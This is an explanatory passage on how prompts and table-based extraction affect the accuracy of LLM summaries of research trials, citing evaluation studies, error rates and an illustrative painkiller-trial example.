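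Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested a more specific instruction. They gave three models 1,200 hospital documents with either a plain prompt or a guarded one, which told them to rely only on the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep uncertain statements uncertain. A program searched the models' texts for 9,184 conditions named in the documents and checked whether, for example, "possible pneumonia" had become "pneumonia". The table shows the results for summaries written for other clinicians, with the plain prompt before the arrow and the guarded one after it.

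| Model | Conditions mentioned | Of these, same certainty | Of these, stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% |

Multiplying the first two percentages gives the share of all conditions that reached the reader with the right certainty. That share rose from 24% to 42% for Claude. Some of the omissions were probably reasonable, since a summary has to leave things out. The guarded prompt helped less when the models rewrote the documents for patients, where the best score for keeping the same certainty was 48%.

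This is good evidence that a prompt can preserve hedges, although just over a third of the phrases were plain negations such as "no" or "denies", so the figures don't measure hedges alone. The guarded prompt also combined several instructions, so the test can't show which of them helped.

When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how much certainty 500 of the phrases expressed, it classified 78% correctly, so misunderstanding the phrases does not fully explain the models' difficulty.

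### Naming the details

Prompts can do more about omission. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, describe a newsletter for doctors that uses OpenAI models to summarise new trials. They used the abstracts of 96 randomised trials to compare the prompt "Summarize this abstract" with a longer one that listed the details to include. A detail counted as accurate only if the summary included it and got it right.

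| Detail | Plain prompt | Prompt with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 45% | 85% |
| Trial phase | 55% | 97% |
| Blinding | 60% | 92% |
| Comparison groups | 76% | 95% |
| Primary outcome | 84% | 93% |
| Patient population | 92% | 98% |

The list helped most with the details that the plain prompt handled worst. These were mostly methodological details, which models tend to leave out of short summaries. Even with the list, about one summary in seven omitted the sample size or got it wrong.

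The gains are large enough to be convincing, but their exact size is less certain. One reviewer scored all the summaries. The article also gives conflicting accounts of which OpenAI models the newsletter used, so a change of model could explain part of the improvement. The models were also old. The evaluation did not cover confidence intervals, drop-outs or limitations, and each summary described a single trial.

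Asking for named sections may not be enough. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, compared seven prompts by having six models summarise eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology. The prompt that asked for sections on background, objective, methods, results and conclusion did not significantly change how closely the summaries matched the abstracts in wording or meaning. The test was small, used automatic scores and did not count study details. Still, a model can fill a section headed "Methods" with "This was a randomised trial", whereas it has to give a number to meet a request for the number of participants.

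### Expert roles and worked examples

People often begin a prompt with "You are an expert reviewer", hoping for a more critical answer. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested such roles on 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, with a general expert role, and with more detailed roles that software had matched to the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5, with no indication of which prompt had produced them.

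The general role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy stayed at 4.05. The best-matched roles raised depth a little more but lowered clarity further. Roles slightly improved answers to requests for advice and slightly worsened answers to requests for an explanation. A summary is closer to an explanation, although none of the questions asked for a summary. The answers with matched roles were also longer and used more specialist terms, which might lead an LLM judge to overrate their depth.

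Pizard and colleagues gave a model an expert role in two exploratory trials of qualitative synthesis, which combines non-numerical findings by looking for patterns and contrasts across studies. In each trial, they compared the model's work with an unpublished synthesis done by hand, so that the model could not have seen the answer in training.

In the first trial, ChatGPT-4o had to identify the issues, challenges and helpful factors reported in two early position papers on evidence-based software engineering, which applies research findings to decisions about software. The method was thematic synthesis, in which reviewers label passages of text and group the labels into themes.

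A plain prompt produced themes that were relevant and traceable to the papers but superficial. When the prompt gave the model an expert persona, many themes still had support in the papers, but several findings were speculative or weakly supported. The themes also fitted together less well, and the model sometimes took unrequested steps. In another test, the researchers told the model to imitate a consensus among several experts, and it seriously distorted some of the papers' arguments. Assigning a role may encourage a model to add what an expert might say, when the user wants to know what the papers found.

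Pizard and colleagues also tried adding worked examples of the task, but ChatGPT-4o did not apply thematic synthesis properly. They do not report a detailed comparison. Earlier, DeYoung and colleagues got closer to an overall verdict on a film by adding an example, but they also changed other parts of the prompt. So there is little evidence on whether an example of a good synthesis would help a model write another.

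Prompt chaining, which divides a task into successive prompts, seems to have been more useful than the role. In the first trial, the researchers requested each step of the synthesis separately and found that this helped them check intermediate results and made the outcomes more consistent. But they did not run the same synthesis in a single prompt for comparison. They also suggest asking for explanations at each step, because the model's later descriptions of its own work were generic.

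### Keeping to the sources

In the second trial, ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered two questions about 12 studies of language models used for qualitative analysis. Their answers about how the studies had evaluated the models were mostly sound. The other question was what limitations the studies had found.

The first answers to the question on limitations included points that the papers merely mentioned, some from other people's research. This is like listing a low dose as a finding of trial B when trial B's paper only noted that earlier trials had used too low a dose.

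Pizard and colleagues then told the models to report only the studies' own results. The answers became much shorter and less speculative, but some still contained points that were not results. The researchers think the models did not consistently recognise which sections of a paper reported its results. The models also missed many of the limitations.

Asking for citations and justifications made the answers easier to trace, although the models sometimes left them out at first. In the first trial, repeated changes to the prompt kept the answers grounded in the papers but sometimes made them less relevant, because a useful finding often needs some interpretation. Al Kalbani and colleagues suspected that the grounding rules in their test on 102 articles had a similar effect.

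These trials show what can go wrong, but not how often. The study is an autoethnography, in which researchers analyse their own experience. Two students near the end of a five-year degree did the work. Pizard supervised them and made the first evaluation, using manual syntheses that Pizard had produced alone or with a colleague. No outside raters compared the plain and persona versions, and the researchers did not repeat identical prompts to see how much the answers varied by chance. The second trial did not use prompt chaining, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had followed the method consistently. They concluded that checking a model's synthesis may take at least as much effort as writing one by hand.

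Prompts can also affect copying. Jaaouine and King added one or two sentences from the abstract to the end of the prompt, so the model read them twice. This significantly increased the word overlap between the summary and the abstract. Sentences chosen at random raised the average score more than sentences chosen for relevance. Jaaouine and King count higher overlap as an improvement, as a sign that the summary has not strayed from its source, but more copying would also raise it. A user who attaches trial B's paper and also quotes its conclusion in the question might get that conclusion back word for word.

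Asking for new wording might reduce copying, but the evidence is indirect. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), a request for novelty led a small model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, to produce more original runs of words in creative writing. In a summary, unlike in a poem, new wording can misreport a source. *BLooP* (2026) changed how Llama generates text, not the prompt, so that its news summaries reused more of the source's wording, and they became more faithful with no loss of readability.

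### Asking for a comparison

An early attempt to specify the kind of synthesis in the prompt came from Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer (2024), in *LLMs4Synthesis*. They gave GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, a much smaller open-weight model, 348 sets of five titles and abstracts, each with a research question. The prompt asked for one paragraph of up to 200 words, with a citation for every claim. It also included one of three instructions:

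- A paper-by-paper synthesis gave a general overview.
- A methodological synthesis compared how the studies were done and how their methods contributed to answering the question.
- A thematic synthesis looked for themes that recurred across the papers.

GPT-4 Turbo scored the results from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including correctness, completeness and how well the text integrated its sources. The three instructions led to almost the same scores, but they may still have changed the content, because none of the scores measured how much methodological detail the text included. A methodological synthesis could have included far more of it without scoring higher. The comparison also lacked a version without a special instruction.

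GPT-4's syntheses scored almost 5 for integration, but the judge was a model from the same family. Fifteen people with degrees in the relevant fields also rated a small sample and preferred GPT-4's syntheses to Mistral's. They commented that both models could miss important numbers and that Mistral's text often read like separate summaries.

Mistral also got the format wrong in about a third of its syntheses, which imitated a whole research article, with headings such as "Abstract" and "Conclusion". Babaei Giglou and colleagues then trained it with rewards for the right length and structure. Nearly all its syntheses came close to the word limit, but its score for correctness fell from 3.66 to 3.09. Further training with GPT-4's quality scores as the reward raised correctness to 4.75, though GPT-4 also judged the results. Both models are now obsolete, but the result shows that a summary can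 follow format instructions and still misreport its sources.

Newer models can sometimes reconcile differing sources while they write. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested this on film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. GPT-5 and one Qwen model represented the critics' disagreements reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained models did much less well. Results were more consistent when a program first combined the critics' opinions on aspects such as plot and acting, and a model was then given a simple prompt to write up the result. Medical trials would need a different way of combining results, because some trials' findings should count for more than others'.

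The most direct test on research papers is Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, answered 3,602 questions from two to four abstracts each. Reviewers had sorted the questions into four types:

- The abstracts agree.
- They seem to conflict, but a reported difference between the studies explains why.
- They conflict and nothing in them resolves it.
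- They do not answer the question.

One prompt only asked for an answer, while another also identified the type of question and explained how to handle it. With the extra instructions, all eight models followed the expected form of answer more often. But on unresolved conflicts, models given these instructions still reached the reviewers' main conclusion only 4 to 34% of the time. The instructions also made some answers less consistent and less well supported by the abstracts.

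An automated analysis found that 69% of the failures came from not committing to a main conclusion. Some of that caution may have been sensible. In one case, some rat studies found that a heart hormone stimulates the release of renin, a kidney enzyme, and others found that the hormone inhibits it. The reviewers chose the second conclusion. Zhang and colleagues kept only conflicts in which the reviewers thought one conclusion clearly had better support, but a reader with just the abstracts might disagree.

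The more detailed prompt also included information that users rarely have. Someone who asks about the painkiller trials does not yet know whether the patients' age explains the difference between trials A and C, since working that out is part of the synthesis.

### An illustrative prompt

The left column below is an example of a complete prompt for the three invented trials. Nobody has measured whether it produces better summaries, and the evidence for some lines is stronger than for others.

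| Line of the prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The attached papers report trials A, B and C of the same painkiller. In about 300 words, explain to a doctor whether the drug relieves pain. | It asks a question, so a list of three summaries is not a full answer. The length leaves room for methods. |
| For each trial, state the design, the comparison group and who knew which treatment patients were receiving. | It asks for the facts behind a label such as "double blind", and should reveal that trial B was open label. |
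| State who took part, how many people started and finished, and how long the trial lasted. | It covers the sample, including trial C's older patients and trial B's 18 drop-outs. |
| Give the difference in pain between the groups, with its 95% confidence interval. Copy the numbers exactly. | It replaces "significant" with the size and uncertainty of the effect. |
| Give the main limitation of each trial, and say whether the authors state it or you inferred it. If you find none, say so. | It asks for appraisal as well as repetition, and shows the reader which limitations need checking. |
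| If a paper does not give a detail, write "not reported". Do not guess. | It gives the model an alternative to inventing an entry. |
| Say where the trials disagree and what might explain it. You may draw conclusions that no single paper states, but label them as your own and name the trials behind them. | It asks for synthesis and makes clear that the rule against guessing does not forbid inference. |
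| Weigh the trials by their size and methods. Do not just count how many found a benefit. | It guards against a two-to-one vote for the drug. |
| Use your own words, except for numbers and technical terms. Put any other borrowed phrase in quotation marks. Keep words such as "may" where the evidence is uncertain. | It discourages unmarked copying without encouraging the model to reword figures or drop hedges. |

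A required field can lead a model to invent an entry. If trial A's paper gave the number of people who started but not the number who finished, a prompt that requires both could produce a plausible figure for the second. Zorcic and colleagues told their model to leave out any detail that the abstract did not report. Even so, four summaries (4.2%) contained information that was not in the abstract. In a later check of 30 summaries, they found one error in the sample size, two in the comparison group and one in the main outcome. They did not test the prompt without this rule, so the size of its effect is unknown.

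If a summary doesn't mention drop-outs, the reader can't tell whether the paper or the model omitted them. If the model instead writes "not reported", the reader has a claim to check against the paper. That claim can be wrong, however, and if the model received only the abstract, it means only "not in the abstract".

Strict grounding carries the opposite risk, that a cautious model will leave out any comparison no single paper makes. Allowing labelled inferences avoids this, but the reader then has to judge whether each one is sound.

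Instructions in a prompt can also limit the space available for one another. With nine instructions and a 300-word limit, the model has to shorten something, and it may include every detail for each trial but cover the disagreement between them in a single sentence. A user could check for this by running the full prompt several times on the same papers, then removing one line at a time and counting what disappears.

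## Recording study details in a table before writing

A single prompt leaves the model to find the details, judge the trials and write the summary all at once. Reviewers separate these tasks. They first copy the details of each study into a table, a step they call data extraction, and write only once the table is complete. A model can work in the same order:

| Step | Fault it addresses | What it leaves |
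|---|---|---|
| 1. Read each full paper separately | Details missing from the abstract, or attached to the wrong trial | Relevant studies that nobody supplied |
| 2. Fill in fixed fields, each with a supporting quotation and page | Omission | Anything that has no field |
| 3. Check the entries against the papers | Wrong or invented details | Mistakes that the checker makes too |
| 4. Appraise each study | Results taken at face value | Judgements on which experts differ |
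| 5. Compare the studies, field by field | Weak synthesis | Explanations that the studies cannot test |
| 6. Write from the table | Copying | Context that did not fit in a cell |
| 7. Check the draft against the table | Details and hedges lost in the writing | Errors already in the table |

The first three steps work best in a new chat for each paper, so that trial B's drop-outs cannot end up in trial A's row. The user should choose the fields before looking at the results and use the same ones for every paper.

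Writing from the table should reduce copying because the papers' concluding sentences are no longer in the model's context. This is a plausible conjecture. The supporting quotations could bring back some copying, so a user might remove them before writing starts, though that also has a drawback.

### The painkiller trials in a table

Part of the record for trial B might look like this. The quotations and page numbers are as invented as the trial.

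| Field | Entry | Supporting quotation | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who started | 60 | "We randomised 60 adults" | 3 |
| People who finished | 42 | "Eighteen participants withdrew before week 4" | 5 |
| People in the analysis | Not reported | None found in the methods or results | 3–7 |
| Who knew the treatment | Patients and clinicians | "Patients and clinicians knew the allocation" | 3 |
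| Comparison | Usual care | "or to continue their usual care" | 3 |
| Difference in pain (95% CI) | −2.5 (−4.1 to −0.9) | "mean difference −2.5 (95% CI −4.1 to −0.9)" | 6 |

The model calculated the number 42 by subtraction, so the figure does not appear in the accompanying quotation. Anyone checking the entry has to repeat the subtraction.

With the other two papers added, the user can compare the trials:

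| Trial | Started | Finished | Analysed | Patients knew their treatment | Comparison | Length | Difference in pain (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | Not reported | 240 | No | Placebo | 12 weeks | −1.2 (−2.0 to −0.4) |
| B | 60 | 42 | Not reported | Yes | Usual care | 4 weeks | −2.5 (−4.1 to −0.9) |
| C | 500 | 455 | 500 | No | Placebo | 26 weeks | −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.3) |

Even the good summary of these trials gave the drop-out rate only for trial B, and nothing in it would make a reader wonder about the other two. The table makes this gap visible because it lists drop-outs as "not reported" for trial A, 42 for trial B, and 455 for trial C.

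The gap matters because trial A provides the best evidence that the drug works. Its investigators analysed all 240 people, but if 70 had left early, the final pain scores for those 70 would be estimates. The 2.5-point difference in trial B could come from all 60 people or only from the 42 who stayed. A draft written from the table can include both points: "Trial A's report does not give the number of people who finished, and trial B's does not give the number analysed."

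An empty cell, unlike a "not reported" entry, means that the model skipped the field or that nobody has looked yet, so the next step is to reopen the paper. A "not reported" entry is easier to check if it lists the pages the model read.

### How accurately models fill in the fields

*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies that compared AI tools with human reviewers. In the five studies that covered data extraction, the tools made errors in 4 to 31% of entries, with a median of 14%. The search for studies ended in January 2025, so these figures are for early versions of tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. They may also understate the error rates, because in many of the studies the researchers already knew the right answers or adjusted their prompts to get better results.

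In tests, newer models' accuracy depended heavily on the type of detail they extracted. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (May 2026), four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, extracted 22 details from each of 91 papers. They matched the experts' entries 89 to 93% of the time for simple categories, 47 to 63% for moderately complex text, and only 3 to 16% for details that required clinical judgement or information from several sections. The scoring accepted only exact matches, so some apparent errors were differences in format.

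*Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports that OpenAI's o3 model was 75% accurate on five trials of therapy for insomnia. Its text entries, such as the study design, were more accurate than its numerical ones.

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) ran the fullest test on clinical trials in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*. They took 58 full trial reports on high blood pressure, diabetes and bone conditions, and compared three models' table entries with those that people had filled in. They did all the runs in April 2025.

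The researchers began with a generic prompt, then tried three changes: asking each model to review its own answers, merging the three models' answers, and tailoring the prompt to the topic. A tailored prompt named the outcomes to look for, such as bone density at the hip and lower spine. The table shows how much of the statistical information each model recovered, including sample sizes, effect sizes and drop-outs.

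| Model | Generic prompt | After self-review | Tailored prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 21% | 23% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 44% | 76% |
| Grok 3 | 39% | 46% | 70% |

Tailored prompts, which specified exactly what to find, raised the share of details recovered by an average of 14.8 percentage points across all kinds of detail. Merging raised it by 5.9 points, and self-review, which had the model look again, raised it by 1.8.

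When the models filled in a statistical entry, it was right 81 to 95% of the time. Missing entries made up 88% of all errors. Wrong values, such as a control group of 17 people recorded as 32, made up 10%. Overgeneralised entries, such as "randomized" in place of a description of how the computer assigned patients, made up about 1%. A Gemini model scored the entries without being given the name of the model that wrote each one, and its scores matched those of human reviewers on 96% of a sample of 900 fields.

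A table filled in this way can therefore look accurate and still have large gaps, including in the limitations field, which is among the hardest to fill. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) had 22 open-weight models extract details from 888 papers on automating literature reviews. The best model gave the right publication year for 97% of the papers, but none recovered more than about 25% of the limitations that researchers had recorded. Some models were right about most of the limitations they listed, but they listed few. Zabaleta and Lin also tested three commercial models, including GPT-5.4, but not on limitations.

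### How errors add up across a row

Suppose that each entry has a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever happens in the other cells. The chance that a row of ten fields is wholly correct is then

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

If each field has a 5% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, about 40% of ten-field rows will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.95¹⁰), as will about 79% of tables covering three trials (1 − 0.95³⁰). At the median error rate of 14% that Clark and colleagues found, about 78% of rows would contain a mistake.

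Real errors tend to cluster, partly because one misreading can spoil several cells. A model that takes its figures from the wrong column of a results table may get the sample size, the effect and the confidence interval wrong together. Suppose 100 rows of ten fields contain 50 errors, again an error rate of 5%. If the errors fell independently, about 40 rows would contain at least one. If they came in clusters of five, each within a single row, only ten rows would contain errors, but half the fields in those rows would be wrong.

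Some fields are also harder to extract than others, and a single hard field is enough to put an error in a row. When Zabaleta and Lin ran Llama 3.3 70B through a whole review, 33 papers reached the extraction stage, and the model got every field right for only four of them (12%).

Some papers are also harder for models to extract details from than others. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had two models fill in 48 fields for each of eight studies of repeat ligament surgery on children's knees. For seven of the studies, both models were fully correct in 81 to 90% of the fields. For the eighth, the figure was 60%, mostly because entries were incomplete.

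The two models also tended to fail on the same fields. GPT-5.2 made 25 wrong entries out of 384 and Gemini 3 Pro made 21. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about

25 × 21 / 384 = 1.4 fields

Both models were wrong in 15 fields. The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct in 95% of the fields, but the categories in its results table add up to 88%.

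Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) gives a similar example from a review of COVID-19 simulations. One field recorded whether a simulation extended or used an existing one. The two AI models agreed with each other on 87% of the entries, but with the human reviewers on only 78% and 80%. The AI models may have made the same mistakes, or the human entries may have been wrong.

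### Checking the entries

A script can check that each quotation appears word for word in the paper, as one did for the database of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, but not whether the quotation supports the entry. If the model had wrongly entered 18 as the number of people who finished trial B, the quotation would still have passed the check.

Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *EviSearch*, describe a system that tries to catch such errors in reports of prostate cancer trials. It fills in a table with 133 fields per trial:

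1. One agent reads the whole report, while another searches for the relevant pages.
2. A third agent fills in the fields itself, then sees the other two sets of answers and chooses the final entries.
3. A checking model reads the page cited for a proposed entry and answers the question itself before comparing answers. This makes it less likely to accept a number merely because it is on the page.
4. The system marks an entry for human review if the first two agents disagree or the checking model reaches a different answer.

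Every value in the finished tables came with a page number and a quotation, and the checking model reproduced 98.9% of the values, but the tables were only 91.7% accurate. Part of the gap comes from cells that the system wrongly left without a value, which have no quotation to check.

The marked cells made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of the errors. Correcting all of those errors would raise accuracy to 95.2%. Also reviewing the cells that both of the first two agents had left empty would raise it to 98.0%, which implies that those cells held roughly another third of the errors. The reviewer would then have to check 63% of the table, but this is a short job for three trials, and "not reported" entries are worth checking even when two models agree on them.

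A value that fails the check may still be correct. Ahuja and colleagues tried a version of the system that accepted a value only if the checking model could reproduce it, and 53% of the values this version removed were correct. When a value fails, someone should check it against the paper instead of deleting it automatically.

These results cover one disease, and an LLM, Claude Opus 5, scored the entries. Human extraction is also an imperfect standard. The researchers cite an audit of meta-analyses that could not reproduce the data for 17% of the trials.

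### Appraising each study

Recording that trial B's patients knew which treatment they were getting is extraction, while deciding how far that undermines the result is appraisal. The evidence on appraisal is harder to interpret.

Clark and colleagues found three studies of risk-of-bias judgements, with error rates from 10 to 56% and a median of 27%. The one study of randomised trials reported 10 to 15%. The other two reported 40 to 56% for observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatment. These results predate 2025.

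Models' accuracy depends on how much judgement the method requires. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (July 2026) cites earlier work in which models were more than 85% accurate with a simple checklist based on what a paper states. Another team found accuracy as low as 57% in some areas with Cochrane's newer tool, RoB 2, which involves more reasoning.

Human reviewers disagree about risk of bias too. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* cites studies in which they agreed with each other between 16 and 81% of the time, so some of the models' "errors" may be judgements that another expert would share.

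The appraisal column should give a reason with each rating so that readers can decide whether they agree. For example, "High risk: patients knew their treatment and scored their own pain, and 18 of 60 dropped out of the study" is more useful than "High risk" alone.

### Merging summaries in stages

When the papers are too long for one prompt, a common alternative to a table is hierarchical merging. A program splits the text into chunks, has a model summarise each one, then joins neighbouring summaries and has the model summarise the joined text. It repeats this until one summary remains. With a set of trials, each paper could be a chunk.

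Each summarization stage receives only the previous stage's text, so if the first summary of trial B omits that the trial was open label, no later stage can restore the fact. A table also restricts what the writer sees, but if it has a fixed field for blinding, a blank there makes the omission visible.

Merging can amplify errors as well as omissions. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried to prevent this by carrying passages of the original text forward along with the summaries. They tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on American court documents and on books, all longer than 100,000 tokens. For one novel, they compared the claims in the larger model's summaries with the book:

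| Method | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| Merging summaries alone | 59% |
| Merging summaries, with source sentences as support | 73% |
| Merging source sentences in place of summaries | 49% |
| Summarising the text directly, cut to fit the context | 60% |

Combining summaries with source text worked better than using either alone. Source sentences by themselves often drew attention to minor details such as casual conversation.

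A table cell with both an entry and a quotation contains the same combination. This is a reason to keep the quotations while the model writes, even though they may encourage copying. The evidence is weak because a few claims about one novel could account for the difference, although automatic comparisons with human-written summaries showed a difference in the same direction. Neither collection resembles a set of separate trials with conflicting results.

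### Two trials in working research teams

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares two reviews by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation. In early 2024, two junior researchers separately reviewed how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI, while the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two AI search tools, Elicit and Consensus.

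The AI-assisted researcher recorded summaries, key details and notes on the papers in spreadsheets and had Claude draft sections from those spreadsheets. This was close to the table-first procedure, except that not every entry had a fixed quotation and page.

| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 |
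| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

AI saved 36 hours before revisions, but the AI-assisted review took almost nine hours longer to revise than the human one. This was partly because it presented findings "in isolation", whereas the human review explained how the studies' conclusions related to one another. Recording details in a spreadsheet does not compare the studies, so comparing them needs to be a separate task.

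Claude 2 worked better on one paper at a time, which supports the first step of the procedure. When it drafted text from a list of several summaries, it made subtle errors. It also described one study as not covering the UK, although a footnote in the paper showed that it did. In a table, that mistake would have appeared as a false "not reported" or "no".

Each review had only one researcher, so differences between the two people could explain much of the result. The reviews had only four papers in common, and the assessors knew which review had involved AI. They judged the finished versions similar in quality.

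*Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger pilot from Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD), a programme that produces rapid evidence reviews for the UK Foreign Office. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten researchers tried three kinds of AI tool on 19 outputs. They rated the tools "ideal" for four of the 19 queries, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for three. The tools were most helpful for getting to know a topic.

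K4DD barred its researchers from uploading documents or using text written by AI, so the pilot could not test extraction from full papers. It is better evidence that upload restrictions can obstruct the procedure. Avis and colleagues warn that some tools' terms make users liable if they upload papers whose copyright they do not own. Running an open-weight model on a local computer avoids sending papers to an outside company, and Ahuja and colleagues designed their system to run almost entirely this way.

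### Tables compared with direct summaries

Earlier results are mixed on whether a table improves a synthesis. Claude 3 Haiku's conclusions agreed with Cochrane's more often when O'Doherty and colleagues added Cochrane's structured record of each study to the abstracts. But DeepSeek V3 became less accurate when Polzak and colleagues had it write structured notes on the studies and answer from those notes.

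One explanation is that the quality of the notes matters more than their format. People had prepared and checked the Cochrane records using the full papers, while DeepSeek V3 worked from notes that nobody had checked. If so, the third step of the procedure is the most important one for users to complete.

A direct test would have one model summarize the same full papers in three ways: without a table, from a table it has filled in, and from a table that people have corrected. Comparing the last two would separate extraction errors from writing errors. For each summary, researchers could count the study details attributed to the right trial, measure the density of copied text, and ask experts who don't know which method was used to rate the synthesis. Egan and colleagues recommend a similar change to their own study, giving both researchers a fixed set of papers.
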